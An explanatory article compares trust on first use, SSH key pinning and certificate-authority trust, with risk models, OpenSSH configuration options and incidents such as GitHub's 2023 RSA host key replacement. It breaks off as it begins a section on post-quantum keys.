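# Trust on first use and key pinning as alternatives to transitive trust

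## Connecting a key to a name, with and without an intermediary

Trust on first use (TOFU) and key pinning let a computer decide whose cryptographic key it has received without a third party vouching for the key. With TOFU, a program accepts the first key it sees for a name, stores it, and expects the same key from then on. A pin is a stored record of the key or keys that a program will accept for a name, however that record was created. SSH (Secure Shell), the standard program for logging in to remote machines, uses TOFU, as does the messaging app Signal for its users' keys. For some years, browsers also let websites pin keys through HTTP Public Key Pinning. The usual alternative, which the web uses, is transitive trust. A browser accepts a website's key because an organisation it already trusts has vouched for it.

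Someone at a laptop wants to log in to a machine named files.example.org. The SSH program on the laptop (the client) opens a connection, and the machine (the server) replies with a public key, a long number that anyone may see. The public key is paired with a secret key, which should never leave the server. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only a holder of the secret key can decrypt.

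So the client can test whether the machine it has reached holds the secret half. Ylönen (1996), in *SSH*, described how the original program did this. The client picks a random 256-bit number, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it over. Both sides then use that number to encrypt the rest of the session. If a properly encrypted confirmation comes back, the machine at the other end must have decrypted the number, and therefore holds the secret key. (Later versions of SSH use a digital signature for the same job: a value that only the secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the public key.)

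This shows that the machine at the other end holds the secret half of the key it sent, but not that the machine is files.example.org. Anyone can generate a key pair in a moment and send the public half under any name.

A man-in-the-middle attack exploits that gap. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006) describe it step by step in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (RFC 4251). The attacker puts a device on the path between client and server before the session starts. When the client connects, the device answers in the server's place and offers the attacker's own public key. Offering the real server's key would be useless, because the device couldn't decrypt or sign anything with it. The device also opens a second session to the real server, posing as the client. Both encrypted sessions work normally, while the device decrypts whatever arrives on one, reads or changes it, and re-encrypts it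 for the other. The user sees a normal login prompt and types a password, which the device passes to the attacker. The telltale difference on the user's laptop is the wrong public key.

People are bad at comparing public keys by eye. In 1996, SSH host keys were normally 1,024 bits long, or about 309 decimal digits. People can instead compare fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the public key with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second key with the same fingerprint. Ylonen and Lonvick give the example of a SHA-1 fingerprint, which is 40 hexadecimal characters long, short enough to read out over the phone. Stronger hash functions have since replaced SHA-1.

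### A list of keys, or an authority

A client can recognise a wrong key only if it has something to compare it with before connecting. Ylonen and Lonvick describe two trust models.

One option is a local database, in which the client keeps a list pairing each server name, as the user types it, with that server's public key. This requires no central infrastructure or coordination with anyone else, but somebody has to enter the keys and update them whenever a server gets a new one. An office with 50 laptops and 200 servers has up to 10,000 entries to maintain.

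The other model is certification. A certificate authority (CA) signs a statement, called a certificate, that a given key belongs to a given name. The client stores only the authority's own public key, the root key, and uses it to check the signature on a server's certificate. The same office now needs one root key on each laptop and one certificate for each server, or 250 items. A laptop can also recognise a server added after the laptop was set up. The drawbacks, according to Ylonen and Lonvick, are that the authority must certify each host's key before the scheme works for that host, and that the scheme places a lot of trust in the central infrastructure.

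The client has no direct evidence about the server's key, so it relies on the authority's judgment of the server. A Columbia University lecture slide, *Transitive Trust*, gives the general pattern: if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. For the inference to be safe, the client has to assume that the authority really checked that the applicant controls the name, that it has kept its signing key secret, and that nobody has bribed or compelled it to sign something false. A thief with the signing key could certify anything. If the authority leaves the checking of applicants to a separate registration office, the client has to make assumptions about that office too. *Failures of public key infrastructure* (Dumitrescu and Pouwelse, 2024) includes such offices in a list of risks taken from the cryptographers Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier. The list also includes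 a warning that calling an authority "trusted" doesn't settle whether a particular certificate is good enough for a particular purpose.

The risk grows with the number of authorities. A client that lets each of many authorities certify any name has to assume all of this about every one of them, because it will accept a certificate from any of them. Even if the owner of files.example.org chose the most careful authority, an attacker can apply to the least careful. In the Columbia slide's terms, a trust graph is as secure as its weakest link. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client accepts 100 authorities and that each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of issuing a false certificate. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, compared with 0.1% for a single authority.

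Writers disagree about how bad this is. Much of the writing on online reputation treats trust as good and the ability to pass it on as a convenience. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an impossible world*, takes the grimmer view that is normal in security protocol analysis, where trust is a substitute for knowledge one would rather have, so the less of it users need, the better. Christianson calls involuntary transitivity "corrosive" because it takes away people's control over their risks and even their knowledge of them. An earlier paper, *Why isn't trust transitive?*, describes how B can in effect add to A's set of trust assumptions.

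The case for authorities is strong and mostly practical. A shopper who visits an online store for the first time has no stored key for it and knows nobody there who could confirm the key by phone. In *Perspectives*, a paper that set out to improve on TOFU, Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig (2008) still expected banks and large online shops to keep using certificates. Pham and Aura (2011), in *Security Analysis of Leap-of-Faith Protocols*, object to the effort of registering with an authority and to fees that few individuals would pay for a small or temporary system. Free, automated authorities have since removed much of that objection for public websites. Dukhovni (2014), in *Opportunistic Security*, raises a problem that lower fees don't solve. There are so many authorities, not all of which everyone is willing to trust, that two parties may have none in common. Authentication then fails, and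 if the protocol requires it, the parties can't communicate.

### Trust on first use, pins and out-of-band checks

A local database avoids the authority, but how does the right key get into the database to begin with?

TOFU takes the least effort of the ways to connect a key to a name. In Dukhovni's definition, the client accepts and stores a key that comes with a claimed identity, without authenticating the claim. On the first visit to files.example.org, the client doesn't find the name in its list, so it stores whatever key it receives. On every later visit, it compares the key it receives with the stored one. If an attacker was in the middle on the first visit, the client has stored the attacker's key.

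The key that a client stores under TOFU can be wrong. This separates TOFU from a similar practice, in which a free email service gives an address to the first person who asks and that person is the rightful holder by definition. Pham and Aura point out that TOFU is different because somebody could in principle check the stored key against an outside fact, such as who controls the domain name, although the client hasn't done so.

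The record that a client keeps under TOFU is a pin, but a pin can also be installed before the first connection, as when an administrator copies the server's key onto a laptop before handing it over or a developer builds the key into an app. The client then checks the first connection just as it checks all the others. The literature uses these terms loosely. An early draft of the IETF's *Opportunistic Security* (the IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes the internet's technical standards) classes "various certificate pinning approaches" as TOFU and objects that such methods leave the initial contact unprotected. That objection applies to a pin that the client learned from the first contact, but not to a preinstalled one, provided that whoever installed it had the right key.

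An out-of-band check compares the key, or more often its fingerprint, over a channel other than the one the key is meant to secure. For example, the user can phone the administrator of files.example.org and ask for the fingerprint. Ylonen and Lonvick also suggest secured web pages and pieces of paper. The attacker must not control the channel. A fingerprint in an unprotected email over the same network provides little assurance, since whoever swapped the key can swap the fingerprint too. An out-of-band check can be used with either TOFU or pinning, to confirm a key that the client learned on first contact or a pin that somebody delivered beforehand.

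Certification also requires the client to get a first key, the authority's root key, from somewhere. In practice, a list of root keys comes with the browser or the operating system. Pham and Aura observe that most users never verify that list, so they are making a leap of faith too. They make it once for the whole list, whereas an SSH user makes one for each new server, and a single leap is easier to make carefully than many. However, a false root key can be used to certify keys for any name, while a false entry for files.example.org affects only that name.

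A matching key shows that whoever is at the other end holds the same secret key as before, but it isn't evidence that they are honest. A criminal who takes over the server and its secret key will still produce a match.

### Where the idea came from

Tatu Ylönen published SSH on the internet in July 1995 to replace older remote-login programs such as telnet, which sent passwords across the network unencrypted. In the specification that followed in November, *The SSH (Secure Shell) Remote Login Protocol* (Ylonen, 1995), the client authenticates the server at the start of every connection, expressly to prevent man-in-the-middle attacks. This only works if the client has the right key, and there was no infrastructure to supply it. Ylönen explained in a 1996 paper that the client would normally accept an unknown server's key and store it, because this made SSH "usable in practice in most environments".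 Cautious sites could configure the program to refuse unknown servers, and proper validation would come once a public key infrastructure existed. By June 1996, SSH was running at thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of sites in at least 50 countries.

TOFU began as a stopgap, and ten years later it was still officially one. Ylonen and Lonvick advise against allowing unchecked first connections by default, but tolerate them for the "transition time" until a widely deployed key infrastructure emerges. They defend this compromise by arguing that security software doesn't improve security if people don't use it.

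In *Establishing Identity Without Certification Authorities*, published in the same proceedings as Ylönen's paper, Ellison (1996) argued that an identity certificate from a certification authority is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing that a key belongs to the person one has in mind.

Stajano and Anderson (1999), in *The Resurrecting Duckling*, came to a similar idea from household and medical gadgets. A newly hatched duckling takes the first moving thing that makes a sound for its mother. Their proposed device, fresh from the box, takes as its owner the first entity that sends it a secret key, and obeys that owner until an event they call death wipes the key and leaves the device ready for a new owner. Their running example is a wireless thermometer in a hospital. A doctor picks one out of a bowl of ten and needs her palmtop computer to talk to that one and none of the others.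 Stajano and Anderson considered having both devices display a hash of the key for the doctor to compare, and rejected it as tedious and error-prone. They preferred to have the two devices touch, passing the secret through an electrical contact, which leaves no doubt about which two devices are involved. In effect they moved the first contact itself onto a separate channel. (Gutmann, in a later draft that described SSH's method under the name "key continuity", treated it as a variation on the duckling.)

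*Weak Authentication* (Arkko and Nikander, 2002), a workshop paper on authenticating unknown parties without trusted ones, seems to be the first attempt to treat such methods as a family. Pham and Aura take from it the principle of temporal separation, which is that a party can verify that the peer it is talking to now is the one it talked to earlier. Russ Housley described SSH's model on a standards mailing list, writing that with a stored key, one knows one is talking to the same party, "even if it is not the right party". Nikander (2003) replied in *"Weak" enrollment models*, where he called the 2002 paper "a little strawman study" of costs and benefits.

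The method still had no settled name. Engineers often called it a leap of faith, a term that Shirey (2007) defined in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* as an initial protocol step that is vulnerable to attack, with later steps secure if no attack occurs during it. The name "trust on first use" appears to date from 2008, when Wendlandt and colleagues used it for a practice they saw among SSH users, who accepted the key on the first connection without checking it, assuming that no attacker was present.

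## How much protection accepting the first key gives

Take one laptop and one server, files.example.org. Let p be the chance that an attacker intercepts any one connection between them, independently of all the others, and let n be the number of connections. If the client never checks the server's key, every interception succeeds. The user escapes only if the attacker misses all n connections, so the chance of at least one successful interception is

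1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 63%. (Nobody has a good measurement of p, so the figures here are only illustrations.)

Suppose the client uses TOFU and refuses any key that differs from the one it stored. Interception fails from the second connection on, because the attacker can't use the server's real key and the client won't accept another. Only the first connection is at risk, so the chance of interception falls to p, or 0.1%.

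These percentages don't count attackers who only listen. Encryption stops them even on an unchecked first connection, which is partly why Ylonen and Lonvick tolerated such connections.

The drop from 63% to 0.1% depends on the user connecting to only one server and never giving in to a warning. Wendlandt and colleagues name these dependencies as the two main weaknesses of TOFU. Each new server requires another first contact, so with m servers the chance that an attacker intercepts at least one first contact is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. For 500 servers that is about 39%. If the same 1,000 connections each went to a different server, the chance would be 63% again and TOFU would give no protection. Wendlandt and colleagues think the problem is worst on the web, where people visit many sites and often cannot check a key by hand.

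Users can also override the refusal. Suppose that a user who sees a changed key accepts it with probability a. For one server, the chance of at least one successful interception is then

1 − (1 − p)(1 − ap)ⁿ⁻¹

The factor (1 − p) covers the first connection, where the client accepts any key. On each of the other n − 1 connections, an attack succeeds with probability ap, because the attacker must intercept the connection and the user must accept the false key.

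| Share of changed keys the user accepts (a) | Chance of a successful interception (p = 0.001, n = 1,000) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |

A user who accepts every changed key is as badly off as one whose client never checks keys. Accepting just one changed key in a hundred makes the risk eleven times what it would be if the user refused them all, because an attacker has 999 later connections to target and only one first contact. A later section covers how often users accept changed keys in practice.

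### Attackers who can pick their moment

In this model, the attacker appears at random. An attacker targeting a particular person can instead wait for the first contact. The risk under strict refusal is then the probability that the attacker is present on the day of that contact, which is close to 1 if they know the day and control the network.

Pham and Aura collected ways attackers can find out when users are likely to accept an unfamiliar key. At a university, new students log in for the first time at the start of term. When a server loses its secret key, the administrator has to tell everybody to expect a new one, and the days after the announcement are the best time to attack. A disk failure or reinstallation on the user's side wipes the stored keys, so the user has to accept every server's key again. For a laptop that uses 200 servers, that means 200 new first contacts and, at p = 0.001,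 an 18% chance that an attacker catches at least one.

Without such clues, the attacker has to guess which SSH connections are first ones, because they look the same from outside as later ones. An attacker on a busy wireless network must therefore either leave new users alone or attack everyone, which sets off warnings for users who already have the right key. The Host Identity Protocol (HIP), which gives each computer on a network a key as its identity, lacks this advantage. In its leap-of-faith mode, the opening message has an empty field where a hash of the other side's key would normally go, so an eavesdropper can immediately spot a first contact.

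Browsers leaked the same information through timing. The attacker passes along the server's real certificate and times the response. If the browser has already stored the certificate, it responds at once, while a pause of several seconds probably means that a person is reading a warning. In 2011, Firefox fetched the certificate again when the user clicked a button to proceed, and the attacker could substitute a false one at that point. This doesn't work against the SSH programs OpenSSH and PuTTY, because they store the key they have already received, and the attacker can't replace it after noticing the pause.

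SSH also gains some protection because the client starts every connection and is the only side that accepts a key without verifying it, so an attacker has to wait for the client to connect. Pham and Aura found that HIP and a proposed unauthenticated mode of IPsec, a general-purpose protocol for encrypting internet traffic, let either end start a connection and had both ends store whatever key they received. An attacker could then contact a laptop, claim to be files.example.org and get its own key stored under that name before the laptop had tried to reach the real server.

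The first contact can also be safer than the average connection, for users who collect their keys before they travel. In December 2003, on the security mailing list Bugtraq, Thor Lancelot Simon pointed to interceptions of SSH at every recent IETF meeting and on college networks. Weimer (2003), in *SSH vs. IKE trust models*, replied that the attack works only the first time someone logs in to a server from a given machine. Weimer's notebook already held all the keys it needed, so it could use SSH safely over a hostile conference network. Pham and Aura make the same point about mobile users in general, most of whom will have collected their keys before they start roaming. This assumes that users refuse changed keys at the conference. It also doesn't help anyone who borrows a terminal there, although Weimer remarked that one wouldn't know much about the integrity of a borrowed terminal anyway.

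### Staying in the middle

Russ Housley, in the message that Nikander answered in 2003, wrote that the SSH model forces an attacker to be "involved from the very beginning or be locked out forever". An attacker who intercepts the first connection must also intercept every later one to stay hidden, because the client now expects the attacker's key and will detect a mismatch when it reaches the real server. If interceptions are independent and p is 0.001, the attacker has a one in a thousand chance of intercepting the second connection too, so the next login will almost certainly reveal the attack. But an attacker who runs the user's home router or internet provider can remain undetected for years.

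The attack may be exposed too late, because one session is enough to capture a password. Users who log in with their own key pair are better protected, because their signature is tied to that session and an attacker can't reuse it with the real server. Ylonen and Lonvick warn that the attacker can still record whatever these users type.

Pham and Aura test the first key by having the client ask the server for its key again at random times. An attacker who supplied a false key must intercept every request to avoid detection, and one who is on the path half the time has about one chance in a thousand of intercepting ten in a row (0.5¹⁰). If the same key comes back every time, it very probably belongs to the server. Gutmann's *Key Management through Key Continuity (KCM)* similarly proposes that, in ordinary use, trust in a key should start low and rise with the number of times a client has used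 it safely. Existing software jumps from no trust to complete trust at one click. Both methods depend on the client connecting through different networks, because a compromised home router could supply the same false key a hundred times. A handful of matching keys seen from the office, a phone network and a friend's house is quite good evidence.

### The price of refusing

Refusing every changed key is much safer, but not every client does it, because servers also change their keys for legitimate reasons. A client that refuses a legitimate new key cuts its user off from the server.

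Wendlandt and colleagues describe the decision to accept a key as a trade-off between security and availability. A client that can't authenticate a key must either accept it and risk an attack, or reject it and lose the service, at least for a while. Under TOFU, a client with no stored key always takes the risk and connects, but if the new key conflicts with a stored one, the client either refuses to connect or asks the user. Neither choice depends on how likely an attack is, because the client has no information about that. Wendlandt and colleagues propose getting this information from outside observers that record which keys a server has been using.

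Legitimate key changes can easily outnumber attacks. Suppose a server gets a new key once in every 1,000 connections and an attacker intercepts one connection in a million. About 1,000 of every 1,001 warnings are then false alarms, and a user who accepts them all without reading is nearly always right. At the attack rate used earlier, one in 1,000, half of the warnings would be real. Gutmann observes that reinstalling a server destroys its old key unless the administrator saved it, and that this happens more often than one might expect on the frequently rebuilt Unix machines where SSH is popular.

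Pham and Aura note that a key mismatch can mean that an attacker is present now, that an attacker was present at the first contact and has since left, or that the server has a new key. The warning doesn't help much in telling these cases apart. In the second case, the server's genuine key triggers the warning, and a user who obeys the warning can't connect to the real server until somebody deletes the attacker's stored key.

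Pham and Aura suggest that after replacing a key, the administrator give users a secret word by phone. The server would reject their logins until their client sent that word encrypted with the new key, so users could no longer just click OK. A man in the middle could still decrypt the word and encrypt it again for the real server, so the scheme would protect users only if the administrator also read out the new key's fingerprint during the call. The administrator would also have to make a lot of phone calls.

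Some clients of the period gave up the protection without gaining much availability. According to Pham and Aura, Firefox and Safari offered to accept an unrecognised certificate for the current session only, and Chrome did so by default. If a client discards the key after each session, every new session is a first contact, which brings the risk back to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

### Is the first contact a blind leap?

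Defenders of SSH have long objected to the phrase "leap of faith". In Financial Cryptography's *Say it ain't so?* (2008), Ian Grigg presented their argument that people who log in to a server usually know a good deal about it, including when its key should change, so they are taking an educated risk. According to Grigg, critics reply that the first contact is still open to attack and that everyone clicks through the warnings anyway.

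Grigg described a recent example in which a server that colleagues were rebuilding presented an unfamiliar key. Grigg asked the system administrator, who said he hadn't changed it, but accepted the key anyway, reasoning that somebody had to get in and look. The server then prompted for a password, although Grigg normally logged in with a key pair. This made Grigg suspicious enough to have a colleague set a new password before logging in. They found that an intruder had taken over the machine and replaced its SSH program with one that recorded passwords, including Grigg's new one.

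Grigg counted this as a success for SSH, since the warning and the odd password prompt together revealed the intruder. The success was mixed, because knowledge of the server raised the alarm but an expert with every reason for suspicion still typed "yes". The intruder was on the server, not in the middle of the connection. Grigg conceded that the model would have worked "only just" against a real man in the middle, with a single warning. Grigg added in the comments that it had taken a team of administrators to notice.

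Grigg's argument concerns the model's a, the chance of accepting a false key later. Knowing when a key should change can greatly reduce a, but it helps little at first contact, when every key is new and even a well-informed user can't tell by looking whether the key is right. The user can still choose where to make that contact, for instance on the office network, where Weimer's notebook presumably made it. This choice, rather than the knowledge Grigg describes, makes the leap less blind than the critics say. Gutmann concedes that the method's purpose is continuity and that the general problem of getting a first key appears to be unsolvable.

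How serious that is depends on what you compare it with. Ylonen and Lonvick compare accepting the first key with a properly authenticated connection, and call the use of SSH without a reliable link between server and key "inherently insecure". Dukhovni compares it with no protection at all and counts any improvement as a gain. He adds that an eavesdropper who wants to monitor a whole population would have to attack everyone all the time, which somebody is likely to notice.

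### One risky moment or permanent exposure

A client that relies on certificate authorities is not vulnerable in this way at first contact, but it remains exposed to false certificates for as long as it accepts those authorities.

Cloudflare runs a public service for looking up domain names at the internet address 1.1.1.1. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025, apparently while testing its own systems. Fina revoked some within minutes, but one from May 2025 remained in force until September. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but those of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, and an attacker would also have had to intercept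 the traffic. A client that had stored the service's real key and accepted no other would have been safe throughout, but it might have lost access whenever Cloudflare changed keys.

Users can in principle shorten the list of authorities, but Gutmann estimated that cutting it to one or two in Internet Explorer 6 took around 700 mouse clicks.

The same model allows a rough comparison with certificate authorities. Let c be the chance that the attacker holds, for the whole period, false certificates that the client would accept. Over 1,000 connections, the risk with authorities is c times 63%. For a single server, TOFU with strict refusal carries a risk of 0.1%, so it is safer if c is above about 0.16%. If the same connections are spread over 500 servers, the risk under TOFU rises to 39%, and authorities are safer unless c exceeds 62%, which would take an extraordinarily well-equipped attacker.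 This fits practice fairly well. According to *SSH-Passkeys* (2025), TOFU still dominates in SSH, where people return to the same few machines, and authorities dominate in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

Key pinning can also be combined with certificates. In 2003, Weimer offered to write a short script that would download SSH keys from a web page secured by a certificate and add them to the client's list. To interfere, an attacker would have to be on the network path with a false certificate during the download. The client would not need a certificate authority for later connections.

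## SSH host keys: storing, checking and replacing them

How close an SSH user comes to strict refusal depends largely on one client setting. In OpenSSH, a free implementation that comes with most Linux and Mac computers, this setting is called StrictHostKeyChecking. It takes effect during the connection, after the server has shown that it holds a secret key, when the client has to decide whether that key is the right one.

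The laptop and files.example.org first agree on a secret for the session. Each generates a temporary key pair and sends the other the public half. Each then combines its own secret half with the public half it received, which gives both the same number. An eavesdropper can't feasibly work out this number. Both sides compute a hash of the number and what they have exchanged. The server signs the hash with its host key, the long-term key pair that identifies the machine. It sends the signature and the public half of the host key to the client, which checks the signature.

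An attacker can't reuse the server's signature in another session, because the signed hash depends on new values that the laptop generates for each session. Relaying the signature doesn't work either, because a man in the middle runs separate exchanges with the laptop and the server. The two exchanges have different hashes, and the real server signs only the hash of its own exchange with the attacker.

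A server usually has several host keys. An OpenSSH server generates three when it first starts, one each for the signature algorithms RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 (Neef and Wisiol, 2022, *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*). The client and server agree on which one to use at the start of the connection, and the keys the client has already stored affect the choice (Ylonen and Lonvick).

The client then looks up the server's name in a text file called known_hosts, where each line pairs a name with a public key. Each user has one, and an administrator can maintain another for the whole machine. If the key matches, the login continues as usual. If the file has no key for that name, the client normally shows the new key's fingerprint and asks whether to continue. The user can answer yes or no, or paste in a fingerprint obtained from the administrator for the client to compare. If the file has a different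 key for that name, the client prints a large warning.

The table gives the client's behaviour under the four main settings, following OpenSSH's *ssh_config* (2025), the manual for the client's configuration file.

| StrictHostKeyChecking | No stored key for the name | Key conflicts with the stored one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | Refuses to connect | Refuses to connect |
| ask (the default) | Shows the fingerprint and asks the user | Refuses to connect |
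| accept-new | Stores the key and connects | Refuses to connect |
| no | Stores the key and connects | Warns, then connects with restrictions |

The setting "accept-new" is TOFU with strict refusal, as in the previous section's model. The setting "no" is close to not checking at all, though the client's restrictions after a mismatch give some protection. In a warning that Neef and Wisiol reproduce, the client has disabled password login, so an attacker doesn't get the password. Users who log in with a key pair can still connect to the attacker's machine.

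Users can also get around the refusal. The warning gives the file and line number of the old key, and if a user deletes that line and connects again, the client treats the server as one it has never connected to. In the model, a is the chance that the user does this without checking the new key. Deleting the line takes only slightly more effort than clicking OK.

Scripts have nobody to answer a prompt, so people who write them tend to choose "accept-new" or "no". A build system that starts a fresh virtual machine for each job gains very little from "accept-new". Unless somebody has put the right key in the machine's known_hosts file beforehand, the file starts empty and each job is a first contact.

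### Getting the right key before the first connection

The simplest way to avoid accepting an unverified key on first connection is to fill in the machine-wide known_hosts file before handing over the laptop and set StrictHostKeyChecking to "yes". According to OpenSSH's manual, this provides maximum protection against man-in-the-middle attacks, but can be annoying when the file is poorly maintained or users often connect to new servers.

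A server's owner can instead publish the key's fingerprint in the Domain Name System (DNS), which clients already use to turn files.example.org into a network address. The fingerprint is stored in an SSHFP record, which has three fields: a number for the key's algorithm, a number for the hash function, and the fingerprint itself. The client fetches the record, computes the fingerprint of the key the server presented, and compares the two fingerprints.

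An attacker who can intercept the SSH connection may be able to forge the DNS reply too. The standard therefore lets clients rely on SSHFP records only if the records are protected by DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS. In DNSSEC, the operators of the root vouch for the key of .org, and the operators of .org vouch for the key of example.org, so clients are again relying on transitive trust. Clients commonly let a resolver, a server that looks up names for them, check the signatures, and they read the result from a flag in its reply. They then also have to trust the resolver and the network between them and the resolver.

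OpenSSH ignores SSHFP records unless the user turns on the VerifyHostKeyDNS option. If the user sets it to "yes", the client accepts a key with a matching, signed fingerprint without prompting. If the fingerprint matches but has no valid signature, the user still has to decide whether to accept the key.

Few server owners publish the records. Neef and Wisiol searched for them under the domains in a list of the million most popular, and under the names that appeared in public logs of newly issued web certificates over 26 days in December 2021 and January 2022. Wherever they found a record, they tried to collect the SSH server's keys without logging in and compare the fingerprints. They also repeated the DNS query through a resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures.

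| | Popular domains | Names from certificate logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names in the sample | 953,147 | 136.5 million |
| Names with SSHFP records | 105 | 17,672 |
| SSH server reachable | 72 | 11,524 |
| At least one fingerprint matched | 63 | 10,378 |
| Matched, with DNSSEC protection | 28 | 3,896 |

In both samples, only about one name in 35,000 had a record that a client could safely rely on. That understates adoption among SSH servers, because many of these names belong to websites on shared hosting, whose owners have no SSH server. The scan also covered only IPv4, the older type of internet address, and SSH's standard port. The last two rows of the table don't have this problem, but they are hardly more encouraging. More than half of the owners who had published a correct fingerprint had done so without DNSSEC, and about one reachable server in ten matched none of its published fingerprints.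 Neef and Wisiol suspect that misconfiguration caused many of the mismatches, since some records had the right fingerprint with the wrong algorithm number.

Turning on DNS checking also exposed users to an attack that didn't affect those who left it off. In February 2025, OpenSSH (2025) fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-26465, that let an attacker on the network path impersonate any server to a client with VerifyHostKeyDNS turned on. The security company Qualys discovered the flaw, which affected every version from 6.8p1 to 9.9p1, a span of almost ten years. The client mishandled error codes while verifying the host key, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-26465* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. The attack was hard to carry out because the attacker first had to use up the client's memory.

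Host certificates are another option, though they bring back an authority, usually the organisation's own. Each laptop needs one line in known_hosts that accepts the organisation's signing key for names ending in example.org. Replacing a server's key then causes no warning. The authority can certify only example.org's own machines, so it has much less reach than one on the web, and the people who run the servers normally run it too.

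### Replacing a key while the old one still works

Without certificates, no client that has the old host key can distinguish a legitimate key change from an attack. OpenSSH's UpdateHostKeys option avoids this problem for changes that the administrator plans in advance.

Suppose the administrator of files.example.org generates a new host key and leaves the old one in service. A laptop connects, and the server authenticates itself with the old key. After the login, the server sends a list of all its host keys. The client asks for proof that the server holds the private key for each one it doesn't recognise, and the server signs a proof with each of those keys. (In August 2026, OpenSSH (2026) limited the server to one signature per key for each such request.) The client then adds the new keys to known_hosts. When the administrator retires the old key a few months later, a laptop shows a warning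 only if it hasn't connected in the meantime.

The client accepts new keys this way only if it already trusted the key the server used to authenticate itself, or if the user has explicitly accepted that key. If the setting "no" allows a connection despite a mismatch, the server therefore can't introduce more keys. The stored key must also have come from the user's own known_hosts file, not from the machine-wide one or a certificate. OpenSSH turns UpdateHostKeys on by default, except for users who keep known_hosts outside its default location or have enabled VerifyHostKeyDNS.

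All of this works only if the old key is both available and secret. If a disk failure destroys it, the server can't authenticate itself to clients that know only that key, and they report a conflict. Theft is worse because the thief can sign with the key too, and so can intercept the laptop's next connection, pass as files.example.org and announce a further key of the thief's own. The laptop will store that key as well, and it will stay in the file if the user later deletes only the stolen one.

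If the laptop has also stored the server's Ed25519 key, the server can use that key to introduce a replacement for a lost or stolen RSA key. Administrators can also add a stolen key to a list of revoked keys, which the client will refuse from any server. But they have to distribute the list to every client themselves, and a client configured to use a list it can't read will refuse to connect to any server.

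### GitHub's RSA key

In March 2023, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, had to replace a host key it could no longer trust. Many of its users upload and download code over SSH with a program called Git. Mike Hanley, GitHub's chief security officer, explained the change in *We updated our RSA SSH host key*.

That week, GitHub had discovered that its private RSA host key had been briefly visible in a public GitHub repository. It believed someone had published the key by accident, and it had no reason to think anyone had abused it. The key gave no access to GitHub's systems or customers' data. But anyone who had copied it could have impersonated GitHub to users whose clients had stored the matching public key, so GitHub replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March.

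Clients that had stored the old key now refused to connect. They printed the warning "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!", followed by a line about eavesdropping, a note that the host key might simply have changed, and advice to contact the system administrator. Some users may have seen the new key as early as 02:30, two and a half hours before the switch, when it appeared briefly during GitHub's preparations.

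These clients now warned about the genuine server but would have accepted an impostor that had the leaked key. They kept accepting that key until someone removed it from known_hosts, which GitHub could not do remotely.

The change affected only people whose SSH clients used GitHub's RSA host key. People whose clients used its ECDSA or Ed25519 keys noticed nothing, nor did those who visited the website or used Git over HTTPS.

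GitHub's key change also broke a good deal of automation. GitHub Actions, a service for building and testing code automatically, has a standard component for fetching code. Jobs that used this component with an SSH key could fail because it pinned the old host key. GitHub corrected the component under its existing version labels, but some users had pinned it to an exact revision, a common precaution against tampering, and they didn't get the correction until they edited their own files.

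In *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, Johnson (2023) discussed the change with a colleague on a mailing list for software that controls scientific instruments. One of them had received more than 100 emails about failed jobs from an automated build system. Johnson had also found the old key stored under about 20 IP addresses as well as github.com, probably because OpenSSH can record a server's address along with its name. GitHub's instructions covered only the name, and Johnson deleted the other entries by hand.

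GitHub's instructions began with a command that deletes the stored keys for github.com. Users could then paste in the new key from the blog post, which also gave its fingerprint, or run a second command that downloaded GitHub's current keys and added them to known_hosts. Both the post and the download came over HTTPS, so users who followed the instructions relied on certificate authorities to authenticate the new key, even though trust on first use is designed to work without them. Relying on them was reasonable, since a leaked SSH key doesn't help anyone forge a web certificate, and few of GitHub's millions of users could have phoned an administrator.

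Users could also stop after the first command, connect again and type "yes" without checking the new key. They would then be trusting an unverified key again, just when an attacker could expect them to. Nobody seems to have counted how many users did this.

### What it costs to check every warning

Suppose, as in the previous section, that there are 1,000 legitimate key changes for every attack, and that checking a changed key takes five minutes. (Both figures are invented.) Users who check every changed key make 1,001 checks, which take about 83 hours, for each attack they catch. If they miss half of the attacks because they compare keys carelessly, they spend about 167 hours for each one they catch.

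Whether that checking is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attack would do. Cleaning up after a thief who has an administrator's password could easily take an organisation more than 83 hours, though a hobby server probably wouldn't take that long. Often the person who checks isn't the one who would suffer the loss. Peter Gutmann found that SSH users hardly ever check, as a later section describes, and at these odds that doesn't seem foolish.

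Reducing false alarms would cut the time users spend on checks for each attack they catch, which telling them to be more careful would not do. If UpdateHostKeys handled 900 of the 1,000 legitimate changes before anyone saw a warning, users would make 101 checks per attack, taking about eight and a half hours. Each remaining warning would also deserve more attention, since the chance that it was real would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. If users could instead paste in a published fingerprint and finish each check in 30 seconds, the original 1,001 checks would take a little over eight hours. With both improvements, catching an attack would take about 50 minutes.

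### Moving to post-quantum keys

UpdateHostKeys is about to matter more, because server owners may soon have to replace host keys that nobody has lost or stolen. A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 depend on. Post-quantum algorithms depend on problems that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to solve efficiently.

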